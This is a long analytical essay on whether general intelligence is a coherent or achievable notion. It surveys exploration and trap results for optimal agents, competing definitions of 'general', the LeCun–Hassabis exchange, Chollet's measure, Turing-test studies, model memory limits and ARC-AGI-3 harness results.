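Suppose an agent lives fairly comfortably near a cliff path that it has never taken. Its history is compatible with an environment in which the path leads to the highest possible reward forever. To do well in that environment, it must try the path. If it finds nothing, its history is still compatible with an environment in which the second or tenth attempt succeeds. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must therefore keep trying everything forever.

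If each attempt on the path has a 1 percent chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving is about 37 percent over 100 attempts and about 0.004 percent over 1,000, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

The theorem for strongly asymptotically optimal agents says that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. It relies on the following conditions:

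- The agent's guarantee covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, so the agent cannot rule any of them out in advance.
- In the actual environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring. (They add that their results hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents then known, even without this assumption.)
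- An event counts as accessible only if opportunities for it keep recurring and a program could recognise them. At each opportunity, some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of rounds, must also bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could reach this state only by losing much of its ability to act.

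That is often plausible, but the definition of incapacitation also covers agents that have only become safer. Suppose the most dangerous thing an agent could do carries a 1 percent risk of destruction in its first year, and this risk halves every year. The total risk is less than 2 percent, so the agent will probably survive forever. But because the risk falls toward zero, destruction counts as inaccessible and the agent as incapacitated. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated.

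### Giving up the guarantee

Much of the theory of learning agents rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. The two towns are ergodic, since a stranger who makes a wrong turn can make the right one in the next round. With enough time, early mistakes have a negligible effect on average performance.

*Universal Intelligence* claims that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, including a large class of ergodic environments. This claim can't hold for every prior, because a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever trying the better action. An agent also won't risk mistakes unless it believes it can recover from them.

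Cohen and colleagues object that this belief is dangerous when it is false. A program that wrongly assumes every mistake is recoverable may walk off a cliff, whereas one that wrongly assumes its measurement errors follow a bell curve will often do only slightly worse than expected. Even if no environment contained a trap, Putnam's construction would still apply, because nothing the baker does is irreversible for the person predicting him.

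Prior knowledge can help a learner avoid some traps. A visitor who knows that cellars smell of damp can sniff at both doors before she opens one. She will still choose wrongly in a building where the damp smell comes from the garden, so her knowledge helps her only in buildings where the smell comes from the cellar.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

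Mentee's guarantee is only as good as its mentor, who must know enough to stay out of the cellar. People learn about many dangers in a similar way. Edmonds and Gershenson's newcomer can learn from her neighbours which mushrooms are poisonous instead of finding out for herself.

Legg and Hutter respond to the banknote game by asking for good results on average. In their view, an intelligent player takes the actions most likely to succeed given what he knows, even if they occasionally kill him. Suppose he values his life at a million dollars, and the game with the gun takes 20 more bits to describe than the harmless one. Their weights make the game with the gun about a million times less likely than the harmless one. The expected cost of saying "yes" in round 13 is about one dollar, and the expected gain is nearly ten. A game in which he is shot for saying "no" takes about as many bits to describe,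 which is a further reason to say "yes".

This player can do well on average while accepting that he will die in some environments. His average again depends on the prior.

### Which kinds of success remain

The table lists three possible meanings of "succeeds everywhere", where "everywhere" means in all computable environments or, for forecasts, on all computable sequences.

| Standard | Can any agent meet it? | Can a computable agent meet it? |
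|---|---|---|
| Earn nearly as much in total as the best policy for each environment | No, because of traps | No |
| Forecast every computable sequence correctly from some day on | Yes, Solomonoff's predictor can | No, by Putnam's construction |
| Eventually act as well as possible from its current position | Yes, if it looks only a limited distance ahead | No, by the same construction |

Because of traps, no agent can meet the first standard, however powerful it is. The other two standards can be met, but not by any computer, and an agent that meets the third will end up destroyed or incapacitated under the conditions that Cohen and colleagues state. Edmonds and Gershenson are therefore right that every learning algorithm has blind spots where another algorithm does better. They also conclude that there is no general intelligence, but that follows only if a general intelligence must have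 no blind spots.

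## What "general" can mean in general intelligence

Whether a general intelligence can have blind spots depends on what "general" means. A general store can lack some goods and still be general, but a general law of physics has no exceptions. Writers on intelligence use the word in both senses and in several in between.

### Five meanings

Five meanings of "general" are common enough to need definitions. In each definition, g is the candidate for general intelligence, V(g, e) is its expected reward in environment e, and V*(e) is the highest expected reward any policy could earn in e.

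In the most demanding meaning of "general", an agent g does at least as well as every rival b in every environment e, so V(g, e) ≥ V(b, e). Edmonds and Gershenson's argument depends on this meaning. The meaning is coherent, but no agent can satisfy it, because no way of choosing the first turn is best in both towns.

"General" could instead mean competent in every environment, even if specialists do better. Then V(g, e) must be at least c × V*(e) for every e, where c is a fixed pass mark such as 10 percent. Suppose the hallway with the garden and the locking cellar had 100 identical doors, 99 leading to cellars, and gave no reward itself. There are 100 such buildings, one for each position of the garden, and the visitor can't tell them apart. In at least one, her chance of finding the garden is therefore no more than 1 percent. Adding doors rules out lower pass marks in the same way, so no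 agent can be competent in every computable environment.

Even without traps, such as cellars that can't be opened from the inside, a computable agent would fail in a town that offers 100 possible turns and always rewards the one the agent is least likely to make.

A high average is easier to achieve. On this definition, general intelligence requires a universal intelligence score, the weighted average over computable environments, of at least s. Any agent with a positive score passes if s is low enough. No computer can reach the maximum score, and getting close may be impractical. Deep Blue scored at least 0.45 on Hibbard's reference machine, which favors chess, so it would count as a general intelligence if s were 0.4, even though it can only play chess.

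Some people use "general" to mean able to learn anything. For every computable task, some finite amount of time, memory and data must be enough for g to do it. This definition is ambiguous because "data" could include a program. If it does, an ordinary computer with enough memory qualifies, since it can do any computable task once somebody gives it the right program. If the data may contain only examples, no computer qualifies, because Putnam's baker always does the opposite of what the learner predicts, so the learner never learns to predict him.

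Finally, "general" can mean broad over a stated range. Someone chooses a set of tasks, decides how much each counts, and requires that

P(score on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the task is a random draw from the set, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. A version for learners would add a limit on practice time. Take 20 jobs that people in the town do, such as baking a loaf, mending a gate and filling in a tax form, and let δ be 10 percent, so that a candidate must pass 18 of them. Many adults could do that after some practice. Nobody could if the pass mark for each job were the best performance in the world.

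| Meaning | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten everywhere | V(g, e) ≥ V(b, e) for all b and e | No agent can satisfy it |
| Competent everywhere | V(g, e) ≥ c × V*(e) for all e | No agent can satisfy it |
| High average | Universal intelligence of at least s | Possible for low s; no computer reaches the maximum, and getting close may cost too much |
| Able to learn anything | Finite time, memory and data are enough for each computable task | Possible from instructions; no computer can do it from examples alone |
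| Broad over a stated range | Passes on at least a share 1 − δ of the range | Possible for people; the cost depends on the range |

None of the five is contradictory by definition.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over the word "general" in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. As an example, he said people are bad at chess because they can't search through enough possible continuations or hold enough of them in memory.

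Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it is learning, which he took to be the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he wrote that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called this generality "in the Turing Machine sense" and described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

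He also thought chess supported his side, because people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

No single person could design and build a 747, so if Hassabis's examples show that something is extremely general, it may be a civilisation rather than an individual. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepts that groups of people, or people with tools, have a wider range than individuals, but he considers the gain incremental and still far from universality.

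His appeal to Turing machines also removes the limits on human time and memory that LeCun was complaining about. Suppose a chess program needs a billion simple steps to choose a move. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out those steps by hand, but at one step a second, day and night, each move would take about 32 years. Given enough time and memory, almost anybody could beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, this way.

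### A computer with nothing installed

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's distinction between actual and potential abilities is useful for understanding Hassabis's kind of generality. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), they point out that people usually judge animals, including each other, by what they could become rather than what they are. A potential ability, in the usual sense, depends on how quickly and how probably its owner will acquire the actual ability. They ask whether engineers should design machines to be intelligent or only potentially intelligent.

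Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether a universal Turing machine could acquire any ability if speed didn't matter. A new computer with an empty disk is close to such a machine. Somebody could program it to do anything computable within the limits of its memory, but it can't do anything yet. If Turing-machine generality were enough for general intelligence, this computer would already be generally intelligent.

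The computer's potential depends almost entirely on where it is. In an office full of programmers, it will very likely be playing chess by the end of the week, but in the newcomer's town, where nobody can program, it will never learn when the baker opens. Random input wouldn't help. If the shortest suitable program is 1,000 bits long, the chance that 1,000 random bits will match it is about 1 in 10^301. A two-year-old in the same town learns to talk without anyone programming them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe likewise stress that potential abilities depend on which environments are likely.

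In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that if intelligence includes acting promptly, a universal machine could be much less intelligent than the machine it slowly imitates. One might even say that the intelligence is in the code the universal machine is running.

Hassabis could fairly answer that he was talking about systems that learn, and that neither a brain nor a trained AI model is blank. But then he needs a claim about learners, and that doesn't follow from what Turing machines can compute. If a person's predictions are computable, Putnam's baker defeats her too, however much time, memory and data she has. She could follow a rule for working out his hours if someone gave it to her, but that person would have to know the rule already.

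If Hassabis's generality includes following instructions, people may well have it, but so does a computer with an empty disk. A child differs from that computer in how much she learns without a programmer.

### Two tests that leave no way through

LeCun and three colleagues expanded his side of the argument into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They object that in both cases we define generality by what humans do and then call humans general because they fit the definition.

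Chess is again their main example. Carlsen represents the peak of human adaptation to the game, yet computers play far better, and writing a program that does so isn't very difficult. In their view, he is good at chess only by human standards, and we don't notice how weak those standards are because we can't see our own blind spots.

Chess programs can beat Magnus Carlsen, which is good evidence that people aren't the best at everything, but weaker evidence about whether their abilities are broad. One would expect a generalist to lose to a specialist in the specialist's own subject. Carlsen learned chess with a brain that nobody designed for chess, and he can also cook, drive and follow a conversation, which the program that beats him can't do.

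Goldfeder and colleagues then propose that any definition of artificial general intelligence should pass three tests. It must be feasible, so that something could satisfy it. It must be internally consistent, which they take to mean that a definition claiming to be general must cover more than some chosen set of tasks. And it must be assessable, so that researchers can measure their progress. They apply the tests to a table of seven entries and reject them all, four for inconsistency, two for infeasibility and one for being impossible to assess. (OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice, once as inconsistent and once as not assessable.)

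No definition of general intelligence can pass both tests, because one that covers every computable task fails on feasibility and one that covers fewer fails on consistency. Examining seven definitions therefore adds little. The result depends on the assumption that "general" must mean "without limits", although a store can be called general without selling everything.

They foresee the objection that this is only semantics. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led researchers to try to copy humans, which is too narrow a goal. That may be a good reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that what people have been calling general intelligence can't exist.

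Their case for infeasibility rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about being the best and has little bearing on whether a system can be competent. They also argue that a system with a finite supply of energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can use almost none of it on each. Similarly, a learner who divides 1,000 hours equally has 100 hours for each of ten tasks, but only one hour for each of a thousand.

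This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a counterexample. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, such as the one from her house to the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town. If the town has 50 places worth visiting, one map covers the routes between all 1,225 pairs of them.

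Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, and warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. How much an intelligence loses by being broad therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, and a theorem about all possible tasks can't settle that.

Research on planning gives them stronger support. Even some simple, precisely defined kinds of planning problem are intractable in the worst case, and adding uncertainty doesn't make them easier. A planner that must handle any such problem may therefore need an impossible amount of time, whereas a specialist can exploit the structure of the problems it meets. This supports the fourth verdict, that a notion requires too many resources in practice, but still allows a planner to handle a broad range of problems outside the worst cases.

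Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did so well because its designers built it for that one job. They expect a system with both jobs to do worse at proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. That exception is large, because a system containing a protein specialist, a laundry specialist and a switch would be bigger but would do both jobs as well as the specialists do. Edmonds objected that choosing among methods takes resources and can go wrong, but the choice is easy when the tasks are as different as these.

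Their rejection of universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's definition, is less convincing. They call it infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment, but universal intelligence is a scale, and a system doesn't have to be strong in every environment to be measured on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis, whose view they say Elon Musk shares. They deny confusing two notions, because they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are equivalent, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

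The fraction is certainly tiny. A function that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 switches has a table of 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, and most such functions have no description much shorter than the table. No brain or computer could store one, so the count doesn't show that people are specialised compared with anything else. Counting this way also gives every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, even though nearly all of these functions are patternless.

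### Learning speed and the word "utility"

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

LeCun has continued to emphasize learning. In February 2026 he told an audience in India that adaptability is the hallmark of true intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. In May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he said that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training.

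The proposal avoids the charge of inconsistency by not using the word "general". Its first half is still very demanding if taken literally. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can get better results than she does. Presumably it would be enough for a machine to "match or exceed" human results.

The second half has a bigger gap because it relies on utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined. They added this condition to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions and say that the choice is largely independent of their argument.

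The choice can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system needs 10 hours to learn a typical medical task and 90 hours to learn a typical farming task, while another needs 40 hours for either. If medicine and farming count equally, the averages are 50 and 40 hours, and the second system learns faster. If medicine has 80 percent of the weight, the first system's average falls to 26 hours, and it learns faster. Deciding which system has more adaptable intelligence therefore requires first deciding which tasks matter and how much, so the problem of scope recurs in the definition of utility.

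Their criticism of human-centred definitions still holds. AI research aimed only at what people can already do would leave out much that people want done. But Goldfeder and colleagues end up describing an intelligence that is broad over a range somebody has chosen, and so do most of the definitions they rejected as inconsistent.

Speed alone is also a poor measure because a program that already has a chess engine on its disk will seem to learn chess instantly.

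### What Chollet measures

In a 2019 paper, Chollet argues that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or provide unlimited practice.

He gives the example of a program that stores a huge number of situations with a good action for each. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, such a program could master any video game, although it barely generalises. It resembles Block's conversation machine, but it can also handle situations that differ slightly from those in its table.

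Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. If two beginners know equally little about chess and one reaches club standard after 100 games while the other needs 10,000, the first has used its experience more efficiently. The first would get less credit if it had chess openings built in, and neither would get much credit if the test positions were nearly the same as the ones they practised on.

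He had also become more careful about the no-free-lunch theorem since his 2017 essay. He now noted that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe, and he treated how far human intelligence extends as an empirical question.

He answers that it extends surprisingly far but has limits, and he compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, yet people climb Everest and swim the Channel. They would still die almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks the mind follows the same pattern because evolution selected for adaptability, but only in the circumstances our ancestors met.

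He has better evidence for this than the chess example. If people see a few points on a sheet of paper and have to find the shortest round trip through all of them, they get close to the best answer, and quickly. If they have to find the longest trip instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look much alike to a mathematician, but only one resembles walking home. People are also good at navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. (In India, LeCun listed route planning among the things at which humans are terrible. Chollet's evidence suggests that this depends on the route.)

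Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a spectrum and that aiming for absolute generality makes no sense. Anyone who wants to build or measure general intelligence has to choose a scope first. He chooses human tasks because they are the only ones we can currently approach meaningfully, and he wants researchers to compare machines with people.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that their own definition is closest to his, but they disagree with his use of people as the standard of comparison. They also think that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms, but that disagreement is about wording. The first matters more, because a system measured against people gets no credit for learning things that people can't learn.

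### More and less general

Several writers have argued that general intelligence never meant universal ability. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, describe general intelligence in terms of breadth and depth. An agent must perform well, and not just superficially, in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. As Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, they don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no human being has either. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but that doesn't count against human intelligence. Chen and his colleagues conclude that today's large language models are generally intelligent if individual people are.

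Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is good at arithmetic. They call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it doesn't answer Edmonds and Gershenson.

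Even if the range of tasks that counts as "general" has a vague boundary, people can disagree about what falls within it. Daniel Story, in another comment at Daily Nous, complains that Chen and colleagues start from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, a system with no body falls short of their starting definition. They could reply that it isn't a cognitive task, but they would then be choosing which tasks count.

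Chen and colleagues also disagree with Chollet about learning. Critics often object that language models need vastly more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays just as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would agree, but deny that this settles which of the two is more intelligent. So "broad over a stated range" can mean either already being competent across the range or becoming competent quickly, and a system could do one without the other.

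Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that one should assess generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Humans, for example, learned to build machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, though none of our ancestors needed to design such machines. They accept that human intelligence isn't universal and, like LeCun, give the example that people can't play chess as well as the best programs. In their view, generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue, for example, played only chess, whereas a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari games.

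If one method can learn everything that another can, equally well, and other things besides, it is at least as general no matter how much each task counts. When each can do something the other can't, the comparison depends on how the tasks are weighted. For example, a bat can find a moth in the dark by echo and a person can fill in a tax form, but neither can do the other's task. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't say how to count environments and challenges to make the idea exact.

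### Whether generality needs a list of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that the idea of general intelligence can't be exact until someone specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. Claims about general intelligence that omit these are, in the paper's words, "not false but undefined". The paper defines breadth as passing a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution. It adds eight more conditions, including that practice on some tasks helps with others and that the agent's confidence matches its rate of success.

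One of its theorems states that an agent can be generally intelligent under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes an agent that is good at one task and bad at another, and compares a distribution that gives all its weight to the first task with one that gives all its weight to the second. The theorem is true, but a distribution with only one task does little to test breadth. The theorem therefore does not show whether the choice between reasonable distributions would often change whether an agent counts as generally intelligent.

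Another theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy the property if the agent fails at something, but the proof needs a larger change. Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of tasks and the definition allows failure on 5 percent. An examiner who moves 1 percent of the weight to a task the agent can't do raises its failure rate only to about 2 percent. She has to move a little over 4 percent to disqualify it. Small changes can therefore disqualify only an agent that barely meets the definition.

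The paper also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions on a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. It infers from this that every notion of general intelligence needs a distribution. But competence on every task in the list is a well-defined notion that doesn't need one. If an agent scores at least 0.7 on each of ten tasks, its average is at least 0.7 whatever the weights are. This limited form of competence everywhere still requires someone to choose the tasks, but not to weight them.

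## What existing AI systems show about learning and generality

No experiment can cover every possible environment, but researchers can test some of the claims about real machines made by people who deny that general intelligence exists. Edmonds and Gershenson expect a machine that has stopped learning to fail a long Turing test. Critics of language models say that a model can't learn while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to beat general ones. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three claims.

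### Turing tests of five and fifteen minutes

In the standard version of Turing's test, a judge types to a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with a five-minute limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A judge who couldn't tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, as the person 73 percent of the time.

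In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a fifteen-minute replication. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges mistook each system for the person.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 56 |
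| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only about a third of its games, even though its prompt told it to convince the judge it was human. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after testing five prompts and seven models, so people did some of the adapting that Edmonds and Gershenson expect of the machine. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He thinks the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

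Five-minute games are too short to test a claim about long conversations. A typical conversation had eight messages, so a judge had few earlier messages to refer back to. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so most of them weren't testing for learning either.

In the longer study, a typical conversation had 22 messages, and judges still did no better than chance against either language model. The fall from 73 to 59 percent doesn't show that the extra time helped them, because the first figure is for GPT-4.5 and the second is for GPT-5, which the researchers had to use after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. LLaMa allows a better comparison. Its rate among online workers, who were the only judges in the longer study, fell from 65 to 56 percent, but with about 150 games in each study, a fall of that size could be luck.

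Other studies haven't found a clear effect of conversation length. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly identified the human conversation among online discussions 61 percent of the time. They did not do significantly better with longer discussions, and at 16 posts they were close to guessing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, where machines did much worse. Judges took the best system for a human in 38 percent of the English cases, compared with 87 percent for real speakers. Length alone made no significant difference there either.

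*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) comes closer to Edmonds and Gershenson's concern with culture. It reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a language model. At the end of 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Of the 178 opinions they recorded during the games, 66 were right and 70 were wrong. A study this small could easily miss a moderate ability to spot the machine. Still, the result suggests that a model can pick up a good deal of a culture from text, without having lived in it.

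The length of a conversation may also matter less than Edmonds and Gershenson supposed, because a language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far and can return to any earlier topic. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, so 22 messages contain at most 6,600 characters. At that rate, a conversation would take more than six hours to reach 175,000 characters, which a 2026 model can still take into account at once.

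A judge who returned a week later would be a harder test for the machine. Such a judge should quickly expose a model that kept no record of the first conversation, but might not expose one that was given its notes or the old transcript. None of these studies tried this. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or several hours might be more exacting, and suggest letting judges practise with feedback. Even a pass after a year of conversation would be evidence about only one kind of environment, human company.

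### How a model with fixed weights learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates each new token from the preceding ones, using its weights. The calculation can take in only a limited amount of text, called the context window.

Suppose someone describes the two towns to a model, asks which way to turn, and types in the result. After "left: unpaid", any capable model will probably answer "right", and it will keep answering "right" as long as that turn is paid. Its weights haven't changed, but its input now includes a record of the failed turn. Like the stranger's policy, the model is a fixed rule applied to a growing history, so it learns in the behavioural sense. Researchers call this in-context learning.

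If the user then opens a new conversation without that record, the model is as likely as before to start with "left". The newcomer would be in the same position if she forgot the baker's hours every night, and a notebook would help her only if she read it each morning.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of loss, along with much else, in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

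| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 27 | 57 |

The tests of memory storage include ordinary tasks such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft from yesterday, and laying out a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. Neither model scored any points. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", a comparison Edmonds and Gershenson also make. Developers compensate with long context windows, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expect it to fail for tasks that need days or weeks of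 accumulated material.

A model that scored full marks on everything else would still reach 90. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to this and asks whether a system that retains nothing across sessions can be called generally intelligent. Henry Molaison would have lost most of the same ten points, yet few people would deny that he had human general intelligence. The difference may be that he had learned a great deal by storing memories before he lost that ability, whereas GPT-5 acquired its knowledge in training.

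The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 44. The paper puts their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, at about 2, though a strict calculation would give 0 because one of the scores is 0. Anyone who thinks that a single missing ability cripples an intelligence will prefer the geometric mean.

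Some researchers think current AI systems lack the most important ability, which is to keep learning from experience. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning from rewards, argued in a podcast interview in September 2025 that language models can't do this as animals do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast two months later that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined a future AI as an eager young student who would learn each job after starting it.

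*Position* (2026), a paper about explicit memory, goes further, arguing that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and thinking about one's own thinking can't arise from statistical learning alone and depend heavily on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that Molaison had mostly lost to surgery. But his above-average IQ score after the operation counts against the strongest version of this claim, at least for reasoning that takes only a few minutes.

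Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights so it can learn from new experience. The module could be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can train without changing the original ones. But training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Success would be very useful, but Putnam's construction would still apply to a model that changed its weights every night by a computable procedure.

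### Games without instructions

The other approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and improves the record that the model gets back. The best evidence for it comes from a test that is new to every player. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small visual games from ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains a series of tests Chollet created. The player has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by trying actions and watching what happens. Each game has several levels that share the same mechanics and add something new. An agent therefore has to remember what it inferred on one level and use it on the next, as *VISTA* (2026) points out.

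The score counts every action, including those used to learn how the game works. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. If it takes 20, it scores 25 percent. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented this as a way to make the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

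When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about 0.5 percent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The early failures had seemed to support the sceptics. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, took the gap between people and machines as evidence that AI systems lacked a capacity for autonomous learning that is central to human intelligence, a conclusion that held for about six months. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the games with short strings of text instead of pictures, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. The copies were inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that part of the gap may have come from the models'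 poor vision rather than an inability to learn.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes the game's screens to the model, passes the model's actions back to the game, and controls how much of its own past the model receives. With the Standard harness, Astra got back the notes it had written for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also got back its earlier reasoning, and the system condensed conversations that grew too long instead of cutting them off. The table gives Astra's scores in percent at each reasoning level.

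| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many news reports did, including The Next Web's own. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

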